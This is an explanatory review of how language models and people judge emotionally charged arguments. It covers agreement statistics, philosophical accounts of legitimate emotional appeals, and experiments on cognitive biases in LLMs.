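# Emotional appeals in arguments: how the judgments of language models compare with those of people

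## How people and language models judge arguments, and how agreement is measured

An emotional appeal is an attempt to support a claim by evoking an emotion in the audience. Philosophers have discussed such appeals since antiquity, and psychologists and computer scientists now study how much they change what people accept. People have also begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to evaluate arguments as well as write them. Researchers have therefore recently started to study whether emotional appeals that persuade people also affect the models' judgments, and whether the effects are similar.

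For example, Hansard (2024), the official record of the UK Parliament, contains two speeches from a January 2024 House of Commons debate on a bill to create specific offences of dog and cat abduction. Both speakers supported the bill. Jo Gideon described dogs that vanished from gardens after their owners let them out in the evening. She complained that the law treated the theft of a family pet no more seriously than the theft of a phone or wallet, and called this "not just an oversight but an insult" to people in distress. Anna Firth, who had introduced the bill, gave figures: more than 12,000 dog thefts between 2018 and 2022, or seven a day, and a 40% jump in cat thefts in 2021, to a record 560. The bill received its final approval on 24 May, according to the government's notice *Pet Abduction Bill becomes law* (2024).

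In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) asked readers which of the two passages is more convincing. Their experiment studied emotional intensity, meaning how strongly an argument moves its reader, whatever the emotion. Convincingness is how persuasive a reader finds an argument. It differs from soundness, since a bad argument may persuade a reader and a good one may not. Because the question has no correct answer, a dog owner may side with Gideon and a statistician with Firth without either being mistaken.

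Language models now mark essays, assess arguments, rank the outputs of other models and stand in for survey participants, so it matters how they judge emotional appeals. The right behaviour depends on the job. A teacher may want a model to ignore emotional wording when it marks essays, while a campaign that tests leaflets on simulated voters needs them to react as real voters would, with the same weaknesses.

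### Logos, ethos and pathos

Aristotle's division of the means of persuasion is still the usual starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Rhetoric* links the three means to the subject of a speech, the speaker and the listener. Logos is the argument itself, which proves the claim or seems to. Ethos is the character that the speaker displays in the speech. Listeners more readily follow someone who seems competent, virtuous and well disposed towards them. Pathos is the emotional state of the listener, which Aristotle included because people judge differently in different moods. A juror who thinks the accused has done little or no wrong when in a friendly mood thinks the opposite when angry.

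He also thought that a speaker could arouse emotions methodically. He defined anger as a response to an undeserved slight against oneself or someone close, so a speaker who wants to anger an audience should convince it that such a slight has occurred. Gideon's word "insult" suits this method well.

Real arguments rarely rely on a single means of persuasion. Gideon makes a legal point as well as an emotional one. Firth's figure of seven dogs stolen a day also has some emotional force, and she may seem more trustworthy when she admits that the figures are incomplete because some police forces do not register such thefts. Because the passages differ in so many ways, a reader's preference for Gideon's does not show that emotion was the reason.

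### Ratings, comparisons and model judges

Researchers can ask people to rate an argument, say from 1 (not convincing) to 5 (very convincing), but people use such scales differently. Suppose a strict reader rates two arguments 2 and 3, and a generous reader rates them 4 and 5. Both readers prefer the second argument, even though their ratings differ. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because readers only say which of two arguments is more convincing. Chen and Eger chose this method because earlier work had found it more reliable than absolute ratings for subjective judgments, and they allowed three answers: the first argument, the second, or both equally. However, the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from six for four arguments to 1,225 for fifty, and a comparison doesn't show how much more convincing one argument was or whether the reader thought either was good.

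A model judge is a language model used to compare, score or choose between texts. For a pairwise comparison, the prompt (the text given to the model) contains the topic, both arguments, the question and the permitted answers. Small changes in wording can affect the reply, so Chen and Eger wrote three versions of the prompt. One asks only for a label. The other two also ask for a short explanation and show a sample answer, which praises an argument for its statistics in one version and for evoking empathy in the other.

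Language models usually choose each word partly at random from likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Chen and Eger therefore ran each model five times and took the majority answer. If the runs split two, two and one, they counted the arguments as equally convincing. Differences between the runs show how consistent a model's answers are, not how much people differ.

Some judges also favour a text because of its place in the prompt, which researchers call position bias. If Firth's passage always came first, researchers could not tell whether a judge preferred its figures or its position. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, showed the better of two answers first in half of their items. They also sent every original prompt twice to measure how many verdicts change when the text does not. If an emotional rewrite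 changed 12 verdicts in 100 and repetition alone changed 5, they would attribute only the difference of 7 to the rewrite.

The study concerns typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. A researcher can present two passages to such a model in both orders and average the probabilities, so that neither passage benefits from its position. If the model gives Firth a probability of 0.7 when her passage comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the average is 0.6.

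In these tests, one answer counted as the better one from the start. Lukassen and colleagues point out that many uses of a judge have no such reference. When a model rates whether an explanation would help a lay reader, for example, its rating stands in for a human perception. Convincingness can likewise be measured only against the judgments of people, who disagree with one another.

### Three levels of comparison

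A model can resemble people in one respect and not in another. In an invented example, Ada, Ben, Cara and a model each read a plain and an emotional version of four arguments, and choose the more convincing version of each.

| | Argument 1 | Argument 2 | Argument 3 | Argument 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | emotional | emotional | plain | plain |
| Ben | emotional | plain | emotional | plain |
| Cara | plain | emotional | plain | emotional |
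| Majority of the three | emotional | emotional | plain | plain |
| Model | plain | plain | emotional | emotional |

The people choose the emotional version in 6 of their 12 answers and the model in 2 of its 4, both half the time. This is an aggregate match, meaning that people and models give each kind of answer about equally often over a whole set of arguments. The totals alone don't show that the model responds to emotion as people do.

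Yet the model disagrees with the majority on every argument. Item-level agreement means that people and models give the same answer about the same argument, and here there is none. The totals cannot show this because they do not record which argument received which answer.

Person-level prediction, which means predicting how one particular person judges an argument, including where that person differs from others, is harder still. The model's answers match none of Ada's and two each of Ben's and Cara's, so it gets 4 of 12 right, fewer than a coin flip would on average. Even a model with perfect item-level agreement, which always gave the majority answer, would match only 8 of the 12. It would miss the four cases in which Ben or Cara differs from the other two. To get those right, a model would need information about Ben and Cara and would have to answer differently for each of them.

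How much a model's failure matters depends on how the model is used. A pollster who wants to know what share of voters a set of leaflets will persuade might accept a model that gets only the overall share right. This is risky, because a model that is wrong about which leaflets persuade may well get the share wrong for the next set. A teacher needs the right verdict on each essay. For a program that picks the best argument for one reader, predictions about the average reader are of little use.

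### The statistics of agreement

The fourth row of the table consists of majority labels, which reduce several people's answers to the one that most of them gave. Five readers who answer "first, first, first, second, equal" produce the label "first", and so do five readers who all answer "first". The label is convenient, but it doesn't show whether the readers were divided or unanimous.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. It flatters judges who share a habit. Say that a person and a model compare ten pairs, each picks the emotional version eight times, and they agree on eight pairs. Two judges who kept those habits but picked at random would already agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the two judges fill:

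kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa in this case is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each judge had picked the emotional version five times, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The model in the table scores −1 against the majority. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges in medicine, calls the gap between raw agreement and kappa informative. The gap is informative because it widens when one answer dominates, as in this example.

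Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, which makes little sense for graded answers. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. On a five-point scale, the penalty is 1 for ratings of 4 and 5, and 16 for ratings of 1 and 5. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses quadratic-weighted kappa for a graded score because exact matching treats small and large disagreements the same.

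Cohen's kappa handles two judges at a time. Krippendorff's alpha takes any number, which is one reason why *Tiny Moves* (2026) adopts it for a panel of two people and a model. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Ada, Ben and Cara form three pairs, and on each argument two of the three pairs disagree, so the observed disagreement is 2/3. Two answers drawn at random from their twelve, six of each kind, would differ with probability 6/11. Alpha is therefore about −0.22, which means the three agree less than expected by chance. If all three had chosen "emotional" for Argument 1 and "plain" for Argument 3, the observed disagreement would fall to 1/3 and alpha would rise to about 0.39. The original table still has a majority label for every argument. Three people choosing between two answers always produce a majority, so a majority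 is weak evidence that people share a view.

Macro F1 measures how well a model finds each kind of answer, taking the majority labels as correct. For the answer "first", precision is the share of the model's "first" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true "first" cases that the model finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over all kinds of answer, so rare answers count as much as common ones. For example, if the majority labels for ten comparisons are "first" six times, "second" twice and "equal" twice, a model that always answers "first" is right 60% of the time. Its F1 is 0.75 for "first" and zero for the other two answers, so its macro F1 is 0.25. Random guessing among three equally common answers would score about 0.33.

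Correlation, which suits ratings, measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 (they move in exactly opposite directions) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they move exactly together). If people give four arguments 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, although the model scores each argument one point higher. A high correlation therefore shows that a model ranks arguments as people do, but not that it gives them the same scores. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation as a first filter for model judges, then applies Cohen's kappa to those that pass.

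A model's agreement with people should be compared with the agreement people reach with one another, which is called the human ceiling. A kappa of 0.40 between a model and people is poor if people reach 0.80 with one another, but close to the most that can be expected if they reach only 0.45. *Judge's Verdict* uses the average kappa between people as its benchmark, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports raw agreement and kappa for both human-model and human-human pairs.

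The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a model can score above it. Ada matches the majority on all four arguments but agrees with Ben on only two and with Cara on only two. Majority labels smooth out individual quirks, so a model may agree with them more closely than people agree with one another, even if it judges no better than Ada. A fairer test would compare the model's agreement with the labels to that of a person who had no part in making them. People may also disagree because their tastes differ, rather than because they are careless. If Ben and Cara reliably differ in taste, a model with information about their tastes could predict each person's judgments better than the other person could.

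## When an emotional appeal is a reason and when it is a bias

A model that agrees with people about arguments may share their mistakes. Whether people are mistaken to respond to emotion depends on when emotion should affect a judgment.

Emotional bias is a change in judgment caused by emotion that has no bearing on the question being judged. If a juror convicts a man because the victim's mother wept in court, the verdict is biased, since her grief does not show who committed the crime. A councillor who votes for a pedestrian crossing after hearing how a child died on the road is not biased in this way, because the death is evidence that the road is dangerous. A colleague who felt nothing about the death would not obviously be a better judge of the proposal.

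### The fallacy view and its critics

Logicians have long classed appeals to pity, fear and anger as fallacies, meaning arguments that seem good but are not. Konat and Santibáñez (2026) link this suspicion of emotional appeals to traditions that modeled rationality on formal logic and positivism. Brinton (1988), in *Appeal to the Angry Emotions*, traces it back at least to Antoine Arnauld's *The Art of Thinking* (1662).

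Emotions often interfere with the weighing of reasons or take its place, as even Brinton grants, and a speaker can arouse them without giving any reason. Because of this problem, pragma-dialectics, a school that treats argument as a discussion for resolving a difference of opinion, has a rule that a speaker may defend a position only with argumentation. According to Manolescu (2006), in *A Normative Pragmatic Perspective on Appealing to Emotions in Argumentation*, the school usually treats emotional appeals as irrelevant to the discussion. Its proponents concede, however, that emotion and argument can be hard to separate.

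Textbooks have had trouble applying the fallacy view consistently. Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic*, which Brinton discusses, treats an appeal to pity as a fallacy only when the conclusion is a matter of fact rather than sentiment. Pity for a defendant does not show that he was elsewhere on the night of the crime, but it may bear on how leniently to treat him. Brinton objects that Copi admits some appeals to pity are legitimate but still classifies the appeal as a fallacy and offers no way to recognize the legitimate ones. McGraw Hill's *More Rhetorical Devices* lists scare tactics among the devices to watch for, but accepts as excellent the argument that you may die if you don't check your parachute. It adds that anger is never a reason to conclude that something is wrong, though people can have good reason to become angry when they see that something is wrong.

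Brinton's theory of legitimate emotional appeals starts from Aristotle's view that emotions depend on beliefs. Pity, for example, involves believing that something bad has happened to someone who did not deserve it. If that belief is reasonable, so is the pity, and a speaker who gives evidence for the belief gives the audience a reason to feel pity. Brinton calls this "pathotic argument". He evaluates such an argument by asking whether the stated facts, if true, would justify the emotion, and whether they would justify feeling it that strongly. Whether the facts are true is a separate question, as it is for any argument.

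Brinton gives two speeches as examples. In 1846 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, described its cruelties to an audience in England and called for condemnation of slaveholders from every side. Brinton finds the call well grounded in facts that Douglass had documented or could have documented. The other speech, by the Athenian politician Cleon, is a harder case. After the city of Mytilene revolted against Athens, Cleon urged the Athenians to kill its entire adult male population, arguing that Athens had treated the city well and that the revolt was calculated aggression. This may have justified some anger, but perhaps not as much as Cleon wanted, and even great anger might not have justified a massacre.

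The theory makes a moral assumption, that anger is sometimes legitimate. Seneca and other Stoics held that it never is, and if they are right, no evidence could make an appeal to anger a good argument. Brinton sides with Aristotle, who thought that a person who never gets angry at injustice has a defect of character. Brinton also admits that judgments of proportion are inexact, and compares them to the criticism of a work of art. Being inexact doesn't make them arbitrary, but careful judges will often disagree, which complicates any experiment that uses human ratings as its standard.

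Walton (1992), in *The Place of Emotion in Argument*, also did not automatically dismiss appeals to pity, fear and popular sentiment. Macagno and Walton (2010), in *The Argumentative Uses of Emotive Language*, examined the effects of single words. Someone who calls Bob a "bloody criminal" implies that Bob committed a crime and condemns him for it. This is a harsh but fair evaluation if the listener already accepts that Bob killed John. But if the discussion is meant to settle whether he did, the speaker is inviting the listener to skip that question. Macagno and Walton conclude that emotive language is often reasonable, and even necessary, in arguments about values, as long as the conclusion stays open to challenge. It becomes fallacious when it obstructs critical questions or hides the need for them.

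Manolescu pays more attention to the occasion. People criticize speakers for being too vehement, showing too little emotion, or showing the wrong one, which suggests that they have norms for emotional appeals and do not reject them all. Manolescu's own standard is whether the emotion fits the rest of the argument and what the audience can expect. When Douglass spoke in 1852 on what the Fourth of July means to a slave, the intensity of his attack fitted because his listeners already opposed slavery and he announced that he would use severe language. But this standard is not enough on its own, because rage against a minority also fits the occasion at a rally whose audience came to hear it. We can see what is wrong there only by asking Brinton's question about the facts.

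### Two tests for an emotional appeal

Chen and Eger (2026), in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, turned this literature into two definitions that ordinary readers can apply. On the first, an emotional appeal is justified only if the premises justify the conclusion. On the second, it is justified only if the premises justify the emotion. The second definition has three parts:

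- The type of emotion fits the situation.
- The strength of the appeal is in proportion to what the evidence shows.
- The appeal is acceptable under social and cultural norms.

Their rating guidelines include the warning "This chemical puts nearby children in danger." If the evidence is repeated, documented harm to children who live nearby, the warning passes both tests. It passes the first because the evidence supports the claim. It passes the second because fear is a fitting response to danger, strong fear is in proportion to repeated harm to children, and hardly anyone would object to alarming parents about it.

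If the evidence were instead several studies that found no measurable harm, the same warning, word for word, would fail both tests. The evidence would contradict the claim, the situation would give no cause for fear, and frightening parents for no reason is hard to defend. In an intermediate case, where one study found a slight rise in headaches, a mild warning might pass, but a speaker who accused the factory of slaughtering children would be appealing to the right emotion far too strongly.

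An argument's premises can justify pity without supporting its conclusion. Suppose that a flood has killed the parents of four children, who now sleep in a school gym. Pity fits their situation, strong pity is in proportion to it, and few people would find it improper. The premises therefore justify the emotion, whatever the speaker concludes from them. They also support the conclusion that the town should find the children a home, given the moral premise that a town ought to house children who have nobody else. But they are not evidence that the operator of a nearby dam caused the flood. If pity for the children makes a reader more confident of the operator's guilt, the reader is making the mistake that Copi had in mind.

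An argument can also fail only the second test. Someone might give good reasons for repairing a leaking bus shelter but describe the leak as a mortal threat. The council should still repair the shelter, even though a leak is no reason to fear for anyone's life.

The facts that justify an emotion are often missing from the argument. Chen and Eger point out that the circumstances of orphaned children may justify pity even if the speaker never describes them. They therefore gave readers a context with each argument and asked them to judge the appeal against it.

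### How people rate emotional appeals

Their dataset contains 1,176 pairs of an argument and a context. The arguments came from 2025 parliamentary debates about war, migration and refugees, and from Wikipedia-based material on everyday questions such as whether to ban animal testing. Language models added emotion to neutral arguments and altered some contexts, for example by replacing a United Nations report with an anonymous tweet. In a quarter of the pairs, both the argument and the context are original.

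The same emotional appeal can receive very different ratings in different contexts. One argument from the animal-testing debate is that animal research should end because it involves agonizing pain and death. When the context mentioned only mild discomfort and a temporary loss of appetite, this appeal to pity received the lowest possible rating on every criterion. It received the highest rating for logical support and for all three emotional criteria when the context described a toxicity test in which researchers pump a product into animals' stomachs until they die, which can take days or weeks.

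Five people rated each pair. The 295 raters were all native English speakers with a degree, living in the UK or the US. To remove noise, Chen and Eger kept only the three in each group of five who agreed most with the others about overall justification, which left 177 people. This probably excluded some careless raters, but presumably also some careful people with unusual moral views. Whether an appeal is socially acceptable is the kind of question on which such people differ. Even after this selection, all three remaining raters gave the same overall score to only 13.4% of the pairs.

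Chen and Eger used a regression to estimate how closely each criterion is related to the overall score when the others stay the same. Social acceptability had the largest weight (0.399), followed by proportionate strength (0.301), the right type of emotion (0.165) and logical support (0.097). For anger, acceptability had by far the largest weight (0.602). For guilt, it had almost none, and proportionate strength mattered most (0.502), perhaps because people want evidence of responsibility before they accept blame. Acceptability also had more weight in the Wikipedia-based material than in the parliamentary debates. Chen and Eger suggest that readers expect emotion less in informative text, which is close to Manolescu's point about the occasion.

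These weights are hard to interpret because the four criteria correlate with one another at 0.52 to 0.73, and a single underlying factor accounts for over 70% of the variation in the ratings. Many readers may have formed one general impression of an appeal and scored every criterion to match. If so, the weights are a less precise measure of each criterion's separate contribution than one would expect from figures reported to three decimal places.

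Logical support may have had a low weight partly because, as Chen and Eger note, it varied little, since most contexts supported the argument. Their guidelines probably contributed too, because they told raters to base the overall score on the three emotional criteria and did not list logical support.

The same instructions affect another finding. When the context was neutral or opposed the argument, the average overall score was still between 2.42 and 2.72 on a five-point scale, where 2 means weak justification and 3 moderate. Chen and Eger think this complicates the first definition, since people grant an appeal some justification even when the premises do not support the conclusion. The guidelines, however, said that an appeal to a socially acceptable emotion often deserves a 2 or a 3 even when the context strongly contradicts the argument. Chen and Eger may well be right about people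 in general, as the orphans example suggests, but raters who followed the instructions would have produced much the same result.

The finding about strength is more secure. If people regarded emotion itself as suspect, they should give stronger appeals lower justification scores. Severe situations might hide this effect because they justify strong appeals, so Chen and Eger compared 893 pairs of arguments that shared a context but differed in the strength of the appeal. The stronger appeal received the lower score in only 20.7% of pairs. The other 79.3% include ties, so people did not necessarily prefer the stronger appeal in those pairs, and two arguments with the same context may differ in more than strength. Raters also found most appeals in the data fairly well justified, so the comparison provides little evidence about gross exaggeration. Still, it does not support the idea that readers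 penalize emotion as such.

Raters who thought an appeal was too strong for the evidence could choose a reason from a list. Among the specific reasons, scores for proportion were lowest when raters chose an unreliable source, and higher when they doubted how large, likely, near or recent the danger was. We would expect this from Brinton's account, since an untrustworthy source undermines the belief on which the emotion rests.

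### Two models on the same task

Chen and Eger also tested whether two language models, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, can predict these ratings. They let each model improve its own instructions based on its errors on about 80% of the data, then compared its ratings with the human labels on the rest. For overall justification, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.35, which they call low. They conclude that the models have limited ability at the task.

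The agreement among people changes how to interpret these numbers. The last two columns of the table give each model's correlation with the human labels.

| Criterion | Weight in overall score | Correlation between two people | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.399 | 0.328 | 0.135 | 0.370 |
| Proportionate strength | 0.301 | 0.318 | 0.327 | 0.367 |
| Right type of emotion | 0.165 | 0.289 | 0.351 | 0.336 |
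| Logical support | 0.097 | 0.285 | 0.363 | 0.400 |
| Overall justification | – | 0.390 | 0.312 | 0.350 |

Both models fall a little short of the agreement between two people on overall justification, but match or exceed it on most of the separate criteria. The columns are not strictly comparable, because scoring against majority labels favours the models, while removing the two raters in each group who agreed least raises the figures for people. With these reservations, the low correlations are due at least as much to the task as to the models. The clear exception is GPT-5.4-mini's 0.135 for social acceptability, the criterion people weighted most heavily. Two models, one of them small, are also too few to show what language models in general can do.

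### What emotion does to readers

The raters in that study had instructions to ignore how persuasive an argument was. Most other research asks about exactly that.

Early computational work established that emotion plays some part in how people judge arguments. According to the review in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025), Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych found in 2016 that readers mentioned emotion when explaining why one argument convinced them more than another. In 2017, Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues made emotional appeal one criterion in a model of argument quality. Neither study shows how much a given argument gains from emotion, because readers may be wrong about what convinced them, and including a criterion in a model does not establish its effect.

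The kind of emotion seems to matter as well. In *Fearful Falcons and Angry Llamas*, Greschner and Klinger (2024) asked readers how convincing they found each of 300 short German arguments, whether it evoked an emotion in them and, if so, which. The arguments supported statements such as "camels store fat in their humps". Those that evoked pride were rated most convincing on average, followed by those that evoked joy and interest. Arguments that evoked no emotion scored in the middle, and those that evoked anger scored lowest.

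There is very little evidence for pride, because readers chose that label only four times in 900 ratings. The problem with the result for anger is that readers may have become angry because they found an argument unconvincing, not the other way around. One argument in the collection claims that certain vaccines permanently alter human DNA. A reader who knows this is false might find the argument unconvincing and become angry for that reason. Greschner and Klinger asked readers what they felt but did not vary the emotion of the arguments, so their data cannot separate the two explanations.

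They also had three small language models name the emotion that each argument would evoke. The models predicted anger and fear far too often. GPT-4o-mini, for example, predicted fear for arguments with words such as "cancer", "accident" and "explosion", even when the danger was hypothetical or involved sharks. A model may therefore predict an emotion from an argument's vocabulary when readers feel none.

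In a study presented at the EACL conference in 2026, Chen and colleagues varied the emotion in arguments and used a task with correct answers. They started with 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites, 40 for each of five fallacies, including circular arguments and attacks on the person. Four language models rewrote the arguments to evoke emotion with loaded words, vivid mental images or personal stories, under instructions to keep the faulty reasoning intact. Three people then judged each of the 1,000 resulting texts, naming any fallacy they saw and rating how convincing the text was.

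Emotional rewriting made the fallacies harder to identify. The readers' macro F1 was 0.563 for the original arguments and about 0.48 on average for the rewrites. The abstract reports this drop of about 0.08 as a 14.5% reduction, which is relative to the original score. Readers saw a fallacy in about 91% of the original texts and 86% of the rewrites. Added length does not seem to explain the decline, because readers did better on rewrites that added more words. Loaded words, which add the least length, lowered scores the most with three of the four models, perhaps because they are spread through the faulty reasoning itself.

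Yet the rewrites were hardly more persuasive, with convincingness rising by an average of 0.04 standard deviations. The arguments were poor to begin with, and 59% of all ratings were the lowest available, so adding emotion may not have helped them much. Given both results, convincingness should not be used as a general measure of harm, because emotion can make people worse at seeing what is wrong with an argument without making them noticeably more inclined to accept it.

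Readers often did not feel the emotion that a model's text was meant to evoke, so Chen and colleagues also compared the texts by the emotion that readers reported. Texts that evoked fear, sadness or enjoyment were all more convincing than those that evoked nothing, while anger and disgust were associated with lower ratings. Readers detected fallacies better when they felt enjoyment than when they felt nothing (macro F1 of 0.528 versus 0.437), but worse when they felt sadness (0.337) or fear (0.283). Chen and colleagues propose that enjoyment makes people receptive while leaving their critical abilities intact, whereas fear and sadness persuade by weakening those abilities. This evidence is again correlational, and the effect may run the other way, since someone who spots the fallacy in a frightening argument may stop being frightened by it.

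Older psychological research suggests that the relevance of emotion matters. Chen and colleagues cite work by Isabelle Blanchette in which people reasoned less accurately with "if" statements when the content was emotional. They also cite later work by Blanchette and others in which emotion sometimes helped when it was relevant to the problem. If this holds for everyday arguments, relevant emotion could improve a reader's judgment, and experiments that add only irrelevant emotion would not show this benefit.

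### Showing that a preference is a bias

We first need to establish that the emotion made the difference. This requires comparing two versions of one argument that differ only in how emotional they are, which Chen and Eger tried to produce in their 2025 rewriting experiment. Comparing two separate speeches, such as Jo Gideon's and Anna Firth's on stolen pets, is not enough because they also differ in other ways.

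Such pairs are difficult to make because adding emotion can also change the content of an argument. One fallacious argument in the EACL study is that ferrets must be wonderful companions because more and more people own them. The emotional version adds a picture of ferrets darting playfully around a room. This doesn't support the inference from popularity, but it is arguably a new reason to think that ferrets are good company. In another example, a model replaced "don't like" with "hate", which changes the claim as well as its tone. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of rewrites, found that 89% preserved the original reasoning, and dropped the technique that most often disrupted it. But they did not include rewrites in neutral language, so some of the drop in fallacy detection may come from the models' rewriting in general. Testing versions with new wording but no added emotion would show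 how much.

Showing that an emotional appeal causes bias also requires showing that the emotion is irrelevant to the question, which depends on what the question is. Pity for a defendant's hard childhood may properly affect his sentence but not a finding that he committed the crime, and courts have rules about which sympathy is legally irrelevant. Loaded words are irrelevant to whether an argument is circular. Where emotion might be relevant, one can ask, as Brinton does, whether the facts justify the emotion and how strong it is.

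An experiment that measures only how convincing an argument seems can show that emotion influences a judge, whether human or model, but not that the influence is a bias. Convincingness has no correct answer, so finding the sadder of two versions more convincing is not in itself a mistake. The sadness may still have misled the reader about the subject of the argument, but showing this requires another standard, such as a known fallacy, the verdict that the law requires, or a rating of how far the evidence justifies the emotion.

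A judge can also be biased against emotion. If the evidence shows repeated harm to children, an alarming warning is appropriate, and a teacher or model that marks it down for its tone makes a mistake. A model that always preferred the plainer version of an argument would avoid being swayed by loaded words, but it would make many mistakes of this kind.

How closely a model agrees with people doesn't show whether it is biased. If readers overlook more fallacies when the language is loaded, a model that overlooks the same ones shares their bias. A model that catches those fallacies would judge the arguments better, even though it would agree with readers less.

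## What makes a bias in a language model human-like

Researchers often call a model's bias human-like when the model errs where people do. The term can mean at least four things, and the same study may support one and count against another. For example, people might put the chance that a dam operator caused a flood at 40% after reading a dry report, and at 50% after reading one that also describes children whose parents died in it. A model's bias has the same direction if the description of the children raises its estimate at all. It has a similar size if the estimate rises by about ten points, rather than one or forty. It depends on the same conditions if it disappears when the human bias does, such as when readers must list the evidence first. It has the same reasons if it arises from whatever causes the bias in people, perhaps a wish to hold someone responsible for the children's loss.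 The model might instead have learned a pattern from news stories, in which orphans and dams tend to appear with a guilty company.

Each of these is usually harder to establish than the one before, although a model could respond to the same conditions as people but more strongly. A campaign using a model to compare two leaflets only needs it to get the direction right, while a psychologist studying a model to learn why people fall for something needs the reasons to match.

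### Early experiments

People judge the logic of an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tests whether language models do the same, by giving models and people new problems that could not have been in the models' training data. Some were syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. If all students read and some people who read are professors, it does not follow that some students are professors, and people often notice this. They are more likely to accept the same faulty inference when the conclusion is plausible, such as that some students write essays.

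All five models shared a human bias, judging syllogisms more accurately when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were unbelievable. People and three of the models also paid more attention to the logic when the conclusion was unbelievable. The researchers found no such difference for the other two models, Chinchilla and PaLM 2-M, which mostly went by whether the conclusion was believable. This is only a mild departure from human behaviour, because not every study of people finds the difference.

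Another test was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the participant must turn over the two that can test the rule "if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The right choice is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but people tend to choose D and 3, the two cards that the rule mentions. Realistic rules, such as a minimum drinking age, make the task easier for people, and they helped the models too. But the models chose the two mentioned cards less often than people did, and more often chose a card like F, which cannot test the rule. The exact mix of errors depended partly on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

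Later work studied biases in decisions. In 2024 Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues tested models for anchoring, framing and status quo bias, and found that irrelevant changes to the context altered their answers. Anchoring is the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. Framing makes people choose differently when the same facts are put in different words. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives the example of a treatment with a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate". Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are, even when a change would be better on average.

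In the same year, Malberg and colleagues wrote 30,000 tests of 30 biases for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). Each test has a neutral version and a version with a trigger for the bias. In the neutral version of an anchoring test, for example, a manager has to decide what share of a budget to allocate. The trigger version begins with the question of whether the share should exceed 74%. The score is the difference between the answers to the two versions, and it is positive if the answer shifts in the direction of the human bias.

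*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on scenarios written by psychologists. The models' answers were consistent with a human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, and the share was lower with larger models and more detailed prompts. These percentages measure only whether answers lean in the same direction as people's, and they may overstate even that resemblance, because a model that misinterprets a question with two options will often choose the biased one anyway.

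### Errors that people do not make

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish human bias from confusion. They gave seven models twelve classic problems, ten times each, and classified every reply by whether it was correct and whether it was human-like. A wrong answer counted as human-like only if it showed the bias the problem was designed to reveal.

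The models failed on the same problems as people, but most of their errors were not human-like by that test. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, in 21.7% of its replies, but another 44.1% were wrong in other ways. Llama 2 7B, for instance, was given the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant has picked one of three doors and may switch after the host opens another to reveal a goat. It wrote that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, but then concluded that switching made no difference. Many people reach the same conclusion, but without first working out that switching wins.

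The models also responded to help differently from people. Three of the problems had an easier version, with more context or explanation, which people solve more often. Only one of the easier versions helped the models, and it did not help the Llama 2 models. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the classic versions were already in the training data. GPT-4 named the Monty Hall problem in nine out of ten runs of the classic version and in none of the easier version, which fits this explanation.

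The models were also inconsistent, answering the same question well in one run and badly in the next. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call this another kind of irrationality. It's hard to compare this inconsistency with that of people, because they normally answer such a question only once in an experiment.

These are old models, and a resemblance to people can appear and then disappear as models improve. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe an experiment in which Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues gave trick questions to successive OpenAI models. As the models grew, most answers changed from odd errors to the intuitive error that people make, and finally, with GPT-4, to the correct answer. A human-like bias in one model is therefore weak evidence that its successor will have the same bias.

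### The same direction but a different size

In moral dilemmas, language models share people's omission bias but show it more strongly. Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models endorsed inaction more than people did. Their comparison used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 people in the US, according to their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*.

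The same moral dilemmas in which the models exaggerated a human bias also produced a second bias that people did not show. Most of the models tended to answer "no", whatever the question. If "Should I report my brother?" and "Should I stay silent about my brother?" both receive a "no", the advice depends on how the user phrased the question.

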